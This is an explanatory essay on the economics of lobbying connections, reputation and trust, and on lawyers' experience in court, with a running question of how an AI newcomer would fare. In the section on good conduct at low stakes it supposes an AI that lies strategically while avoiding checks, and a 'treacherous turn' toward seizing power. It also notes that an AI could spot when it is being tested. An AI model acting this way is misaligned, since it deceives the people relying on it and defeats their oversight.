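Shared politics is also different from a personal tie. Only 14 of the 2,896 pairs in contact consisted of a former congressional aide and the politician the aide had worked for, so such ties can't explain the results about ideology. They may still have mattered a good deal to the people who had them. Sixty-four lobbyists had a former boss in Congress at the time. If each had only one, about 22 percent were in contact with that former boss, nearly ten times the rate for pairs in general. The figure would be lower if some had several.

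### When a senator leaves office

Lobbyists with good connections earn more than others, but they may also be more able. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2011) separated the effects of connections and ability by studying former congressional aides who had become lobbyists. It measured how their revenue changed when the politicians they had worked for left Congress.

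American lobbying firms had to report every six months what each client paid them and which lobbyists had worked for that client. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used the reports for the 22 half-years from 1998 to 2008 and matched the names to records of congressional employment. They credited each lobbyist with the full value of every contract that named him. In simplified form, they estimated

log(revenue) = α + β × (former bosses still in office) + other factors

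Each lobbyist has his own α, a fixed effect that captures whatever about him stays the same over the years, such as talent, charm or education. The other factors include his experience as a lobbyist and general changes in the market for lobbyists with ties to the same party and chamber. The estimate of β therefore comes from comparing lobbyists who lost a connection with similar lobbyists who kept theirs.

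Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue on average when that senator left the Senate. For a typical former aide, that meant about $182,000 a year less in contracts, though their pay did not necessarily fall by the same amount. Revenue showed no clear trend before the senator's exit, dropped in the first six months after it, and was still down 20 percent three years later. Some former aides also stopped lobbying, so the figures for those who continued probably understate the total loss.

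A lobbyist's ability and general knowledge of lawmaking don't change when the senator he used to work for retires, so the sudden drop in his revenue is good evidence that clients had also been paying for something else. That may not have been friendship alone, because he also knew what the senator worried about and which arguments bored her, and this knowledge lost its use when she left. An AI might learn some of it from speeches and votes, but would find it harder to replace the senator's willingness to take the lobbyist's call.

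Lobbyists lost more when the departing politician was more powerful. They lost 36 percent if a senator had sat on the Finance Committee, which handles taxes, and 31 percent if the senator had sat on Appropriations, which handles spending. For the House of Representatives, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. A senator is one of 100 members rather than 435, and can hold up a bill by refusing to let debate end. But lobbyists with ties to departing members of Ways and Means, the House's tax committee, lost 35 percent. The researchers found no significant loss in either chamber when the departing politician had sat on none of the main tax and spending committees.

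These committee figures rest on small groups, because Senate exits affected only 88 lobbyists in all. Still, they fit the idea that clients pay for a lobbyist's ties to someone who can decide the issues they care about, since friendship with a powerless member seems to have had little market value.

The lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue after losing what was, for many of them, probably their best connection. Some of that business must have come through other people they had met in Congress, whom the study didn't count, and some from their skill. The data don't show how much came from each, so connections could be nearly everything or just a useful extra.

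### Whether clients pay for contacts or expertise

Bertrand and colleagues compared contacts and expertise directly, using records of about 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. Friendships aren't recorded, so they counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if he had donated his own money to that politician's campaign. The median donation was $500. They counted a lobbyist as a specialist if at least a quarter of his work, by value, was on the same issue in every year he was active.

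When politicians changed committees, lobbyists who knew them tended to follow them to their new issues. If lobbyists sold only expertise, a health lobbyist would stick to health when a friend in Congress moved from a health committee to a defence one. The overlap between a politician's new issues and those a lobbyist took up was 17 to 77 percent larger if the two already had a connection, with the smaller figures coming from stricter comparisons. Lobbyists followed politicians of their own party in this way, but not those of the other party.

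Expertise helped lobbyists connect with politicians from the other party. About 26 percent of the specialists connected to a politician belonged to the other party, compared with 17 percent of the non-specialists. This makes sense if politicians want information, since two advisers with opposite biases can expose each other's exaggerations. A politician who only traded favours would have no obvious reason to prefer the other party's experts to its generalists. But on average, specialists from the other party made up only 7.6 percent of a politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from her own party made up 59.1 percent.

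Clients paid 8 to 10 percent more for a contract if the lobbying team included someone connected to a politician who worked on the issue, and 3 to 5 percent more if it included a relevant specialist. Bertrand and colleagues also used lobbyists' moves between teams to estimate how much each one added to a contract's value. Lobbyists with five or more connections brought in 6 to 10 percent more than those with fewer, while specialists earned no premium.

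The premium for connections also depended on which party held power. In 2005, when Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, Republican lobbyists brought in up to 30 percent more than Democratic ones. By contrast, when spending on an issue rose, generalists began lobbying on it too, and the specialists' average revenue didn't increase.

These prices reflect scarcity as well as usefulness. A client may need both a sound argument and somebody to deliver it, yet pay little for the argument because many people can supply one. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that lobbying firms may bring in experts from industry or universities. The low premium for expertise therefore doesn't show that information is useless. Still, a newcomer with only information to offer is at a disadvantage, because clients can already buy it cheaply. An AI that wrote expert memos for almost nothing would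 lower the price further, and connections would then make up an even larger share of what clients had to pay for.

Donations are a rough measure of connection. Of 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress, only 39 percent had donated to the relative. Donation records also captured just over half of the people on a published list of those close to Boehner, and about 40 percent of the pairs of former aides and bosses that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues had identified. Missing so many ties probably makes the measured premium too small. But lobbyists with lucrative contracts also have more money to donate, which may explain some of the link between donations and revenue. There was no systematic sign that lobbyists gave more to politicians who gained better committee seats or faced close races, which makes it less likely that the donations were mainly attempts to buy favour.

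### From access to influence

Both studies measure what clients paid, and clients can be wrong about what they are getting. A client that wins an exemption can seldom tell whether it would have passed anyway, and its lobbyist has an interest in reporting that meetings went well. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that clients get a return on their money. They infer it from clients' eagerness to hire well-connected people.

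A lobbyist who delivers every meeting he promises provides access, but he has influence only if he changes what an official decides. A committee chair could see him every week and still vote as she would have without him. The lobbyists she is friends with are also likely to be people who already agreed with her. Butler and Miller (2022) note in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* that few studies have found a relationship between lobbying and the final outcome of bills, partly because few legislatures publish which groups lobbied on which bill.

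In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024) ran four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions. This result counts more against a newcomer who has only expertise than against a veteran with connections, because the experiments didn't test the value of connections. Three lobbyists are too few to show that expertise never works. Measuring public positions may also miss some of the most important influence, since a committee chair can quietly let an exemption into a bill without changing her position on anything.

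A lobbyist's connections lose value when the people they know leave their jobs. Strickland (2020) argued in *The Declining Value of Revolving-Door Lobbyists* that this happens to former state legislators who lobby, as newcomers replace their old colleagues. But he counted how many former legislators became lobbyists and did not measure what their services were worth. In *The contingent value of connections* (2023), he used records from around 1949 to 2009 to compare how many clients former legislators and other lobbyists had. The former legislators' lead in clients grew in most states, and by the end of the 1980s they had on average more than twice as many as other lobbyists. Their lead grew more slowly where turnover among legislators was high.

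Client numbers only approximate income, which few states record in a usable form. Still, Strickland's finding about turnover is consistent with the Senate evidence that a connection to a politician is worth most while that politician holds office. An actor without connections would therefore be at less of a disadvantage in a legislature with term limits. It might also have less to gain there, because term limits seem to shift some of the legislature's influence to governors and agencies, where other people have their own connections.

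### Room for a well-informed stranger

None of these studies included an actor with no connections. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues compared former congressional aides only with each other, and many of the lobbyists whom Bertrand and colleagues classed as unconnected probably knew someone in Congress too. An actor with no connections could be much worse off than a former aide whose revenue fell 24 percent when his senator left office.

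A background in government isn't essential, however. In the data that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used, lobbyists with no federal government experience brought in 44 percent of lobbying firms' revenue. Each brought in about $170,000 a year on average, compared with about $350,000 for former congressional aides. Some of them will have made friends in Congress by other means, so the figure doesn't show that lobbyists can succeed without connections.

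The evidence supports a moderate version of the claim that lobbying depends on personal connections. Connections to powerful officials are worth money to clients, probably because they make officials more likely to listen. Nobody has shown that clients can't get officials to listen without them, and there is only limited evidence that connections change decisions.

An AI with better information but no connections would do worst on issues like the dairy exemption, where a busy committee chair settles the text in private and too few people are affected for anyone else to look closely. It would have a better chance with an official who wanted a second opinion and could check the answer quickly. For the exemption, the easiest approach might be to give its memo to the veteran lobbyist, since clients without connections already hire people who have them.

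## Why trust and reputation take time to build

The chief of staff trusts the veteran lobbyist because she thinks he is both competent and honest. She expects his farm counts to be usually right, and she doesn't expect him to give her a false one even if a client would pay him well for it. A long enough run of correct figures can establish competence, but honesty is harder to establish because a clever liar would also give correct figures until a false one paid better.

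### How many cases competence takes

Suppose the newcomer wants to show that fewer than 1 in 100 of her figures are wrong. If her true error rate were exactly 1 in 100, and one error made another no more likely, her chance of getting n figures right in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. That chance shrinks as n grows, so a long flawless run counts against an error rate that high. By the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, the run is long enough once someone who errs 1 time in 100 would have at most a 5 percent chance of managing it:

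0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

She needs 299 correct figures and no errors. A single error along the way raises the total to 473. The same calculation for other error rates gives these waiting times:

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, all correct | At one case a week | At one case a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 7 months | 7 years |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | nearly 6 years | 75 years |
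| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 58 years | 749 years |

Greater ability doesn't shorten the time it takes to build a track record. A newcomer who never made a mistake would still have to wait for 299 occasions on which somebody wanted a figure and later found out whether it was right. Institutions determine how often such occasions arise. Elections to the House of Representatives come every two years, and the Supreme Court has one term a year. An election does produce 435 House results in one night, but they tend to swing together, so predicting them all correctly is closer to one success than to 435 separate ones.

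The veteran's reputation may be much stronger than the evidence for it, because only the figures that somebody checks count as evidence. If he has supplied two figures a month for fifteen years, that makes 360, enough to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100 if all were checked and found correct. But the chief of staff stopped checking long ago. If she checked a tenth of them and found no errors, those 36 figures rule out only error rates above about 8 percent.

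She also may not need to be so sure, because how reliable a source has to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If relying on a wrong figure would hurt her 99 times as much as relying on a right one would help, she should want the source to be right at least 99 percent of the time. If it would hurt nine times as much, 90 percent is enough, and she can establish that with 29 cases in seven months. The wait is therefore fairly short for routine questions, but very long when failure would be a disaster and cases are rare, as with advice on a constitutional crisis.

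An AI that collected one case a week in each of the fifty state capitals could reach 299 cases in six weeks, provided that people in all fifty pooled their experience and treated its copies as one actor.

### When keeping a promise pays

Economists study promises with repeated games, in which the same parties deal with each other period after period. Suppose a relationship is worth v to the veteran in each period, and that he could gain g, once, by telling a lie that would end it. The number δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is the value he puts today on a dollar he would receive one period from now. It is lower if he is impatient, and also if the relationship might end for other reasons. By lying, he would give up

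δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × v

His promise to tell the truth is therefore credible if

g ≤ [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × v

If the chief of staff's trust brings him $20,000 a month and δ is 0.95, the multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, and he would refuse any bribe up to $380,000. If there is also a 10 percent chance each month that she will leave her job, his δ falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the largest bribe he would refuse falls to about $118,000. If she would also catch only half of his lies, that amount falls to about $59,000.

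This condition does not depend on the past, which is a serious theoretical objection to the claim that trust takes time to build. A newcomer whose future dealings with the office were clearly worth $380,000 would be as credible on her first day as the veteran is after fifteen years.

The chief of staff has to know roughly what v, δ and g are. She can make a fair guess about the veteran, who has a mortgage, an office near the capitol and ten years to go until retirement. She would find it harder to judge an AI's goals and how much weight it gave to the next year. She also couldn't be sure that the same system would still be running then, since developers replace their models often.

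A lasting name can help with that last problem. According to the wiki page *Kreps (1990)* (2016), the Stanford economist David Kreps argued in a 1990 book chapter that a reputation can belong to an identity separate from the person or firm behind it. If a retiring lobbyist can sell his firm, he has a reason to protect its name until his last day. A developer might protect the name of an AI product in the same way, even if it replaced the underlying model every few months.

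### Why good conduct at low stakes proves little

The chief of staff can't see people's motives, but she can watch what they do. A dishonest person who knows she is watching can pretend to be honest. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out how far such pretence can go. Their model is about a reputation for toughness, but the reasoning also applies to honesty.

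A monopolist has stores in many towns and faces one potential competitor in each, in turn. A competitor that stays out gets 0. If it enters, it gets b (a number between 0 and 1) when the monopolist gives way, and b − 1, which is a loss, when the monopolist fights. Fighting costs the monopolist 1 and giving way costs it nothing, but it does best when the competitor stays out. The game theorist Reinhard Selten had shown that if everyone knows these payoffs, the monopolist never fights. It has no reason to fight in the last town, because there are no later competitors to deter. The last competitor knows this and will enter whatever happened earlier, so the monopolist has no reason to fight in the second-to-last town either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

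Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. This gives an ordinary monopolist a reason to fight too, since giving way even once would reveal that it is ordinary. When n towns remain, a competitor stays out if it thinks the chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting is above bⁿ. In one example, that chance starts at 1 in 10 and b is ½. The competitor stays out with four towns left, when b⁴ is 1 in 16, but enters with three left, when b³ is 1 in 8. In a series of 100 towns, the first 97 competitors would therefore stay out, even though there is a 9 in 10 chance that the monopolist is ordinary. In the same issue of the journal, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied similar questions using models with more institutional detail.

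Good conduct is evidence of honesty only when a dishonest person would probably have behaved differently, and a lobbyist who would lie for the right price also has reason to be scrupulous about small things. Suppose a chief of staff thinks a lobbyist is equally likely to be honest or to be an opportunist who lies only for more than $100,000. After 300 accurate figures on minor bills, she should still think the two equally likely, because an opportunist would have given her the same figures. If she instead thought the lobbyist equally likely to be honest or to be a careless liar who falsifies one figure in ten whatever the stakes, 20 accurate figures would make her 89 percent confident that the lobbyist was honest.

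High intelligence makes this problem worse. A more capable opportunist can better judge which figures people will check and which lies are worth the risk, so a spotless record is weaker evidence of honesty in a brilliant AI than in a mediocre lobbyist. In the extreme case, an AI expects one betrayal to give it so much power that it will never need anyone's cooperation again. Future dealings are then worth nothing to it, and no record of past cooperation is reassuring. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls such a betrayal a "treacherous turn".

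A lobbyist who only pretends to be trustworthy can still be useful, though. As long as he expects a long and profitable future, the chief of staff gets accurate farm counts, which is mostly what she wants from him. Institutions also tend to raise the stakes in stages. A member may handle a minor bill, then a budget line, then a negotiation with the other party, and each stage exposes people who stay honest only when less is at stake. Trust takes so long to build partly because strong temptations are rare and a legislature can't easily arrange them.

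### What reliability was worth to rose growers

Kenya's rose exporters gave economists an unusual chance to put a value on trust. The exporters sell partly at auctions in the Netherlands and partly through direct relationships with foreign wholesalers. Courts can do little to enforce direct sales because roses spoil quickly. A buyer can refuse to pay and claim that the roses arrived in poor condition, and the exporter can't prove otherwise.

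*The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) uses four years of customs records to study 189 relationships between rose growers and wholesalers. It applies a version of the condition for a credible promise. In the week when a wholesaler's order was worth most, usually around Valentine's Day, the grower could have sold the roses at auction instead, and the wholesaler could have kept them without paying. Neither did, so the relationship must have been worth at least as much to the two of them together as the roses would have fetched at auction. On average this minimum was 3.84 weeks of the relationship's normal revenue, and the true value could be much higher.

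When Macchiavello and Morjaria followed the same relationships over several seasons, they found that a doubling of past shipments was associated with a rise of roughly 50 percent in a relationship's value. In the records, the average relationship was 830 days old and had involved 310 shipments. The true averages are higher, because about two in five of the relationships had started before the records began.

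In their model, the wholesaler starts with some confidence θ₀ that the grower is reliable. An unreliable grower fails on any given shipment with probability λ, and a reliable one never does. After τ successful shipments in a row, the wholesaler's confidence is

θ₀ ÷ [θ₀ + (1 − θ₀)(1 − λ)^τ]

Suppose a wholesaler is initially 50 percent confident that a grower is reliable, and that an unreliable grower fails on 1 shipment in 100. After 310 good shipments, the wholesaler is 96 percent confident. The wholesaler gains far more confidence from the first hundred shipments than from the last hundred.

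In January 2008, violence after a disputed election left growers in the affected regions without half of their workers on average, and they couldn't fill every order. Auction prices were higher than most wholesalers were paying, but the growers gave up money to keep their promises to wholesalers. Their auction sales fell by about 50 percent, while their direct deliveries fell by only about 16 percent.

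In the crisis, growers' reliability rose with the number of past shipments in a relationship, up to about 500, and then declined. The model predicts this pattern, because a new relationship isn't yet worth much sacrifice, and a wholesaler who has had 800 good shipments won't stop trusting the grower over one bad week. Firms getting better at working together would not explain the decline, though it might also make relationships more valuable with age.

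"These relationships take time," Morjaria said in an American Economic Association summary of the research. In the rose trade they took about two years to build, even though there were roughly three shipments a week and the wholesaler could see at once whether the roses had come. Few lobbyists give the same office three figures a week that it can check, so trust may take longer to build in lobbying.

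### Newcomers' dues

A bad reputation also has to stay with the person who earned it. If anyone can return under a new name, a stranger may be an honest beginner or a cheat starting over. Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, show that a community can still sustain a good deal of cooperation if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members for a while.

The dues that newcomers pay, in the form of lower earnings, have to exceed what a cheat would gain. Suppose that cheating once brings in $500, and that a newcomer earns $100 a month less than an established member. If the lower earnings last less than five months, a member can profit by cheating, changing names and starting again. Honest newcomers also have to earn less, because nobody can tell them apart from the cheats. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement achieves significantly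 more cooperation under their model's assumptions, which include a large number of players who meet at random and sometimes make mistakes.

Suspicion of newcomers is a bigger obstacle for AI agents than for human lobbyists, because anyone can give an AI agent a new name in seconds, while a person can't easily change identity. Even a perfectly honest agent would face this suspicion, however intelligent it was. But the amount of suspicion depends on how easy it is to get a new name, and rules can change that. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides from the University of Luxembourg, lists two alternatives to distrusting newcomers: charging for names and having people commit to a single one. A legislature could require every AI agent that contacts its members to use one permanent registered name, and newcomers would then have less suspicion to overcome.

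In practice, the disadvantage of starting without a reputation can be small. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured it in *The value of reputation on eBay* with the help of John Swanson, a vintage postcard dealer and co-author. Swanson had an eBay feedback score above 2,000, with a single complaint. He made up pairs of similar lots and sold one of each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names with no history. He gave the same service under all eight names.

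Over twelve weeks and 198 pairs of lots, buyers were willing to pay about 8.1 percent more to the established name, or about $1.23 on the median price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 18 percent. Swanson sold 63 percent of the lots listed under his established name and 56 percent of those under the new names. Some of that gap may reflect buyers' own experience of him rather than his public score, because past customers accounted for 24 percent of the bidding on lots under the established name and only 11 percent on lots under the new ones.

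The new names collected between 5 and 17 positive ratings each during the experiment, with no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. In a follow-up with 35 more pairs, one or two negative ratings made no measurable difference either, perhaps because most buyers looked only at the overall score. So a dozen good sales didn't noticeably reduce Swanson's price advantage over a new seller, though that advantage was only about a dollar a sale.

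eBay's own figures illustrate how much evidence it takes to tell good sellers apart. Resnick and colleagues cite data on sales from a single day in 1999. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no poor ones, 0.71 percent of sales ended in a poor rating. Among those with at least 500 positive ratings and no poor ones, none of 352 sales did. By the calculation used for the newcomer's farm counts, 352 clean sales rule out only failure rates above 0.85 percent. They don't show, at 95 percent confidence, that the experienced sellers were any safer than the beginners.

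Postcard buyers on eBay risk fifteen dollars and expect nearly every seller to be honest. A committee chair who relies on a stranger's account of a bill risks far more, and the stranger usually wants something from her. The eBay result shows that people will deal with strangers at a small discount when little can go wrong, but it doesn't show how much being a stranger would count against someone in a legislature.

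### The hours it takes to make a friend

Friendship takes up both people's time. Jeffrey Hall, who studies communication at the University of Kansas, estimated that two people need about 50 hours together to go from acquaintances to casual friends, about 90 to become friends, and more than 200 to become close friends, according to the university's *How to make friends?* (2018).

In the first part of Hall's research, 355 adults who had moved in the previous six months described someone they had met since. They reported how many hours they had spent with that person and how close they had become, according to the news article *It takes roughly 200 hours to become best friends with someone*. The second part followed students. Wellman's *Time & Close Friendship* reports that about 43 hours together in the first three weeks doubled the chance that an acquaintance would become a casual friend.

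These figures rely on people's memories, and cause and effect may partly run the other way, since people spend more time with those they already like. They still show how much the frequency of contact matters. Two aides who spend ten hours a week together outside work would reach 50 hours in five weeks. A lobbyist who gets fifteen minutes a month with a chief of staff would need almost 17 years.

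An AI could be available at any hour, but a chief of staff's time is limited, and other people want it too. However likeable the AI was, how quickly they built a relationship would depend on how much time she chose to give it. Hall measured closeness rather than trust in someone's figures, and a chief of staff can trust a lobbyist's figures without being close to the lobbyist.

### Guarantees, checks and audits

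If the chief of staff can check a claim herself, she doesn't need to trust the person who makes it. Similarly, a Kenyan grower can sell roses at the flower auctions without knowing anyone, because auction staff inspect and grade them and the auction house takes the buyer's payment and passes it on. Of about 100 established exporters, only 56 had an active direct relationship with a foreign buyer, so many had built a business without one. Two of the earlier studies that Resnick and colleagues review found a similar pattern for collectibles on eBay. In one, a seller's negative ratings reduced the chance of selling a sports card only if no professional had graded it. In the other, reputation mattered more for ungraded comic books.

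Testing can cover the 299 cases in an afternoon. A legislature's research office could ask an AI to estimate the number of dairy farms in 299 counties where the office already had reliable counts. If the AI couldn't have looked up the answers and got them all right, it would have shown that day that it was competent at counting farms. For any skill with known right answers, this is a strong objection to the claim that trust takes time to build. The objection doesn't apply to judgements with no known answer, such as how a senator would react to an offer that nobody has made her. Tests are also poor evidence of honesty if the AI can tell when it is being tested.

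Certificates and recommendations can shorten the wait but don't remove it. In Macchiavello and Morjaria's formula, with the same 1 percent failure rate, a wholesaler who starts out 50 percent confident needs 293 good shipments to become 95 percent confident. If a trusted certificate raises the starting confidence to 90 percent, 75 shipments are enough. Macchiavello and Morjaria suggest that certification schemes and business associations exist partly because buyers' first impressions matter so much.

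An audit can make a promise credible without checking every claim. If an auditor checks a random one in ten of the veteran's figures, and being caught in a lie would cost him the relationship worth $380,000, each lie costs him $38,000 on average, so he has no reason to tell one that would earn him less. An AI might be easier to audit than the veteran, because its developer could keep a copy of every message it sent, while most of what he says to chiefs of staff goes unrecorded. But even an auditor who read every message would still have to notice what the AI had left out.

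A newcomer with no relationship to lose can put up money instead. If giving a false figure would bring her $100,000, she could deposit that amount with a third party and forfeit it if the figure proved false. If only half of false figures were discovered, she would have to deposit $200,000. When a seller doubts that a customer will pay, an advance payment serves the same purpose. The economists Pol Antràs and Fritz Foley, whose work Macchiavello and Morjaria cite, found that customers of an American food exporter paid in advance more often when the relationship was new.

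Visible spending can help build trust even if nobody holds a deposit. A lobbyist who expects to earn $380,000 from honest dealings can afford to sink $150,000 into an office in the state capital, but someone who plans to tell one $100,000 lie and leave would lose money by doing so. The chief of staff can therefore learn something about the lobbyist's plans from the office, as long as honest dealing is worth more than the lie. When a single lie could win a client billions, a dishonest lobbyist could afford the office too, so the chief of staff would learn very little from it.

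These substitutes work best for farm counts, deliveries and payments, because an outsider can tell whether someone kept the promise. Many political promises are vaguer. A committee chair may agree to drop an amendment this year in return for a colleague's help next year with something neither of them can yet name. No auditor could say later whether the colleague had done enough, and no court would enforce a deposit on the promise. The chair has little evidence except how her colleague has treated such promises before, and each one can take a year or more to test.

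## Experience and standing in the courts

If a dairy farmer unknown at the courthouse files a proper complaint against a pollution order and pays the fee, the court has to deal with it, whereas a committee chair can leave a stranger's memo unread. Being unknown should therefore hurt a brilliant newcomer, human or machine, less in court than in a legislature. Yet clients still pay a great deal for experienced lawyers, and some of what those lawyers sell resembles what veteran lobbyists sell.

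### Why repeat players tend to win

Marc Galanter's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* (1974) is the best-known account of this advantage. Galanter divides the parties to lawsuits into one-shotters, who seldom go to court, and repeat players, who go often. A tenant facing eviction is usually a one-shotter, and the company that owns her building is a repeat player. The company knows the court's staff and how the local judge runs a hearing. It can write its next lease with the last dispute in mind, and tenants' lawyers take its threats seriously because they have seen it carry them out.

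Repeat players can also choose which cases to fight. Suppose an insurer expects 1,000 similar claims over the next decade, and the courts have yet to settle a legal question that would add $10,000 to each, so the answer is worth $10 million to the insurer. A claimant with a sympathetic story and a $50,000 claim raises the question. The insurer can offer her $200,000 to settle, then wait for a claimant with a weaker case and fight that one up to an appeal court. She has strong reason to accept, since she will never be in court again and gains nothing from a better rule. After enough such settlements, the precedents favour insurers, even if every judge is fair and the insurers' lawyers are no more skilled than the claimants'.

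Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, describe Galanter's explanation as essentially structural. An AI could quickly remove part of the structural advantage, because a system that had helped ten thousand tenants would know a judge's habits as well as any landlord does. But if it owed each tenant the loyalty a lawyer owes a client, it couldn't ask one to turn down a good settlement for the sake of the others. To pursue better legal rules, it would need a client with a long series of cases, such as a tenants' union.

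Repeat players also tend to be rich, and judges may simply agree with them more often, so their record in court can't show how much experience helps. Comparing lawyers gives a better idea.

### Getting a case before the Supreme Court

The United States Supreme Court, unlike a trial court, chooses its cases. Lawyers send it thousands of petitions a year. The justices' clerks, young lawyers who usually serve for a year, summarise the petitions in memos. The Court takes a case if at least four of the nine justices vote to hear it.

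*The Echo Chamber*, a 2014 Reuters investigation by Biskupic, Roberts and Shiffman, examined about 10,300 petitions that private lawyers filed with the U.S. Supreme Court between 2004 and 2012. It singled out 66 of the roughly 17,000 lawyers involved. The Court accepted 21 percent of the petitions that carried one of these names, compared with about 5 percent of private lawyers' petitions overall. The 66 were involved in 43 percent of the cases the Court agreed to decide. Thirty-one of them had been Supreme Court clerks, and 25 had held senior posts in the Solicitor General's office, which represents the federal government before the Court.

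The 21 percent success rate is somewhat inflated because Reuters chose the lawyers partly for their successes. To qualify, a lawyer had to average at least one petition a year and have had at least three accepted. If a thousand lawyers each filed nine petitions with the ordinary 5 percent chance of acceptance, about eight of them would have three or more accepted by luck alone, and those eight would have a success rate of at least 33 percent. Luck probably accounts for only a small part of the list of 66.

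Clients and lawyers also choose each other. Companies with strong cases can afford famous advocates, who can turn down hopeless cases. Asked about this in *Chewing over the "power bar"*, Biskupic accepted that this kind of screening could occur, but added that these lawyers also work hard to make long shots look worth hearing. Justice Anthony Kennedy told Reuters that the leading lawyers were a step ahead of the justices in spotting cases the Court would want.

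The justices' comments to Reuters suggest that a lawyer's name does matter, mostly by keeping weak lawyers out. Clarence Thomas said that any number of people would vote against a petition "if they think the lawyering is bad." Antonin Scalia said he had never voted to take a case only because a good lawyer was on it, but had voted against borderline petitions that were badly presented. Clerks sometimes mention in their memos that a case has good counsel. A trusted name thus partly serves the same function as a gatekeeper lobbyist.

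An unknown AI that wrote superb petitions might get them past the clerks more easily than a lobbyist without connections gets a meeting, because a clerk has to read at least some of every petition and can see whether it is well drafted. A lawyer's reputation still helps, because a clerk can't tell from a petition how well the case will go at oral argument.

### Winning once the case is there

Justice Samuel Alito told Reuters, "It's the case, not the lawyer." The evidence is mostly against him, though by how much is in dispute.

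In a 1995 study of Supreme Court cases from around 1980, the political scientist Kevin McGuire found that petitioners won about two-thirds of the time. Petitioners have an advantage because the Court tends to take cases in order to reverse the lower court's decision. When the petitioner's lawyer had more Supreme Court experience than the opponent's, the petitioner won nearly three-quarters of the time. Later research was less consistent. One team found that Justice Harry Blackmun gave experienced lawyers higher marks for oral argument in his private notes, but that these lawyers were no more likely to win the justices' votes.

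Nelson and Epstein (2022), in *Human Capital in Court*, tried to make a fairer comparison by studying private lawyers who all faced the same opponent, the Solicitor General's office. They examined all 1,080 cases argued between the 1980 and 2017 terms in which that office represented one side. The private side won 35 percent of the time, and in a third of the cases its lawyer had already argued before the Court at least once. They then matched cases with experienced lawyers to cases with first-timers who were alike in other ways, such as the quality of their law school, whether they had clerked at the Court, and which side they represented. In the matched cases, experience raised the chance of winning by nearly 14 percentage points.

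That figure depends on the matching. When Nelson and Epstein used all the cases and adjusted statistically for the same characteristics, they found no significant effect on who won, although individual justices were still more likely to vote for the experienced lawyer. They also looked for signs that experienced lawyers took over the better cases. In 21 percent of the 214 petitions they checked, the lawyer who argued the case had not led on the petition, and these changes were unrelated to the lawyer's experience or to who won. This check would not detect an experienced lawyer who chose a strong case from the start.

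If the 14 points are real, they weaken the claim that experience takes years to build, because Nelson and Epstein counted a lawyer as experienced after a single earlier argument. An hour in the courtroom can't teach anyone very much, so it is more likely that preparing for one argument teaches a good deal, or that the lawyers who get a second case were already good at it.

*The SCOTUS Tournament* (George et al., 2025) examined 7,077 cases from 1970 to 2023 and concluded that experience gives a meaningful advantage but doesn't decide cases. *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can't Win Them All* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that first-timers representing petitioners won 55.2 percent of the time against other first-timers and 51.8 percent against lawyers who had argued more than ten cases. Clients pay over $2,000 an hour for such experienced lawyers. Albert Yoon, who co-wrote the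 study, told Bloomberg Government that the fee is trivial compared with the stakes, so a cautious client pays it anyway. These figures don't adjust for the strength of the cases, and the best lawyers may get the hardest ones. Still, a newcomer who wins about half the time against the most experienced advocates is in a far better position than a lobbyist who can't get officials to return calls.

The effect of connections on case outcomes is harder to detect than the effect of experience. Nelson and Epstein found virtually no benefit from having clerked at the Court or from working at a Washington firm. But Shieh, Szmer and Bird (2025), in *When the Courtiers Return to the Marble Palace*, studied justices' votes from 1993 to 2014 and found that a petitioner's lawyer who had once clerked for a justice was about 12 percent more likely to win that justice's vote, but only about 5 percent more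 likely to win the vote of any other justice. The difference could come from affection or from inside knowledge of how the former boss thinks, but in either case it affects only one of the nine votes.

Shieh and colleagues also report a benefit for lawyers who had clerked only in lower appeal courts and had no personal history with any justice. They take this as evidence that clerks gain skills as well as relationships. But the estimated benefit varies widely, from under 3 percent when the former clerk represents the petitioner to over 14 percent when the former clerk represents the other side. It is hard to see why knowledge of appeals should help one side five times as much as the other. Their method also makes little allowance for nine justices voting on the same case after hearing the same lawyers, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

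Shieh and colleagues cite work by Ryan Black and Ryan Owens showing that lawyers win more often while they work in the Solicitor General's office than they do later in private practice, when they have more experience. Their ability can't have fallen much. Some of the drop may reflect the government's choice of cases, but some probably comes from losing the office's credibility.

### Lawyers assigned by chance

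Evidence from ordinary criminal courts is better, because some of them assign lawyers to defendants more or less at random. Those lawyers can't build good records by choosing cases that are easier to win.

In Las Vegas, the public defender's office assigned its lawyers to hearing dates months ahead, before anyone knew which defendants would appear. Abrams and Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, used these assignments to compare 76 lawyers across 11,866 felony cases. Clients whose lawyer had ten more years in the office received sentences that were 1.2 months shorter on average, or 17 percent. Where a lawyer had gone to law school made no significant difference.

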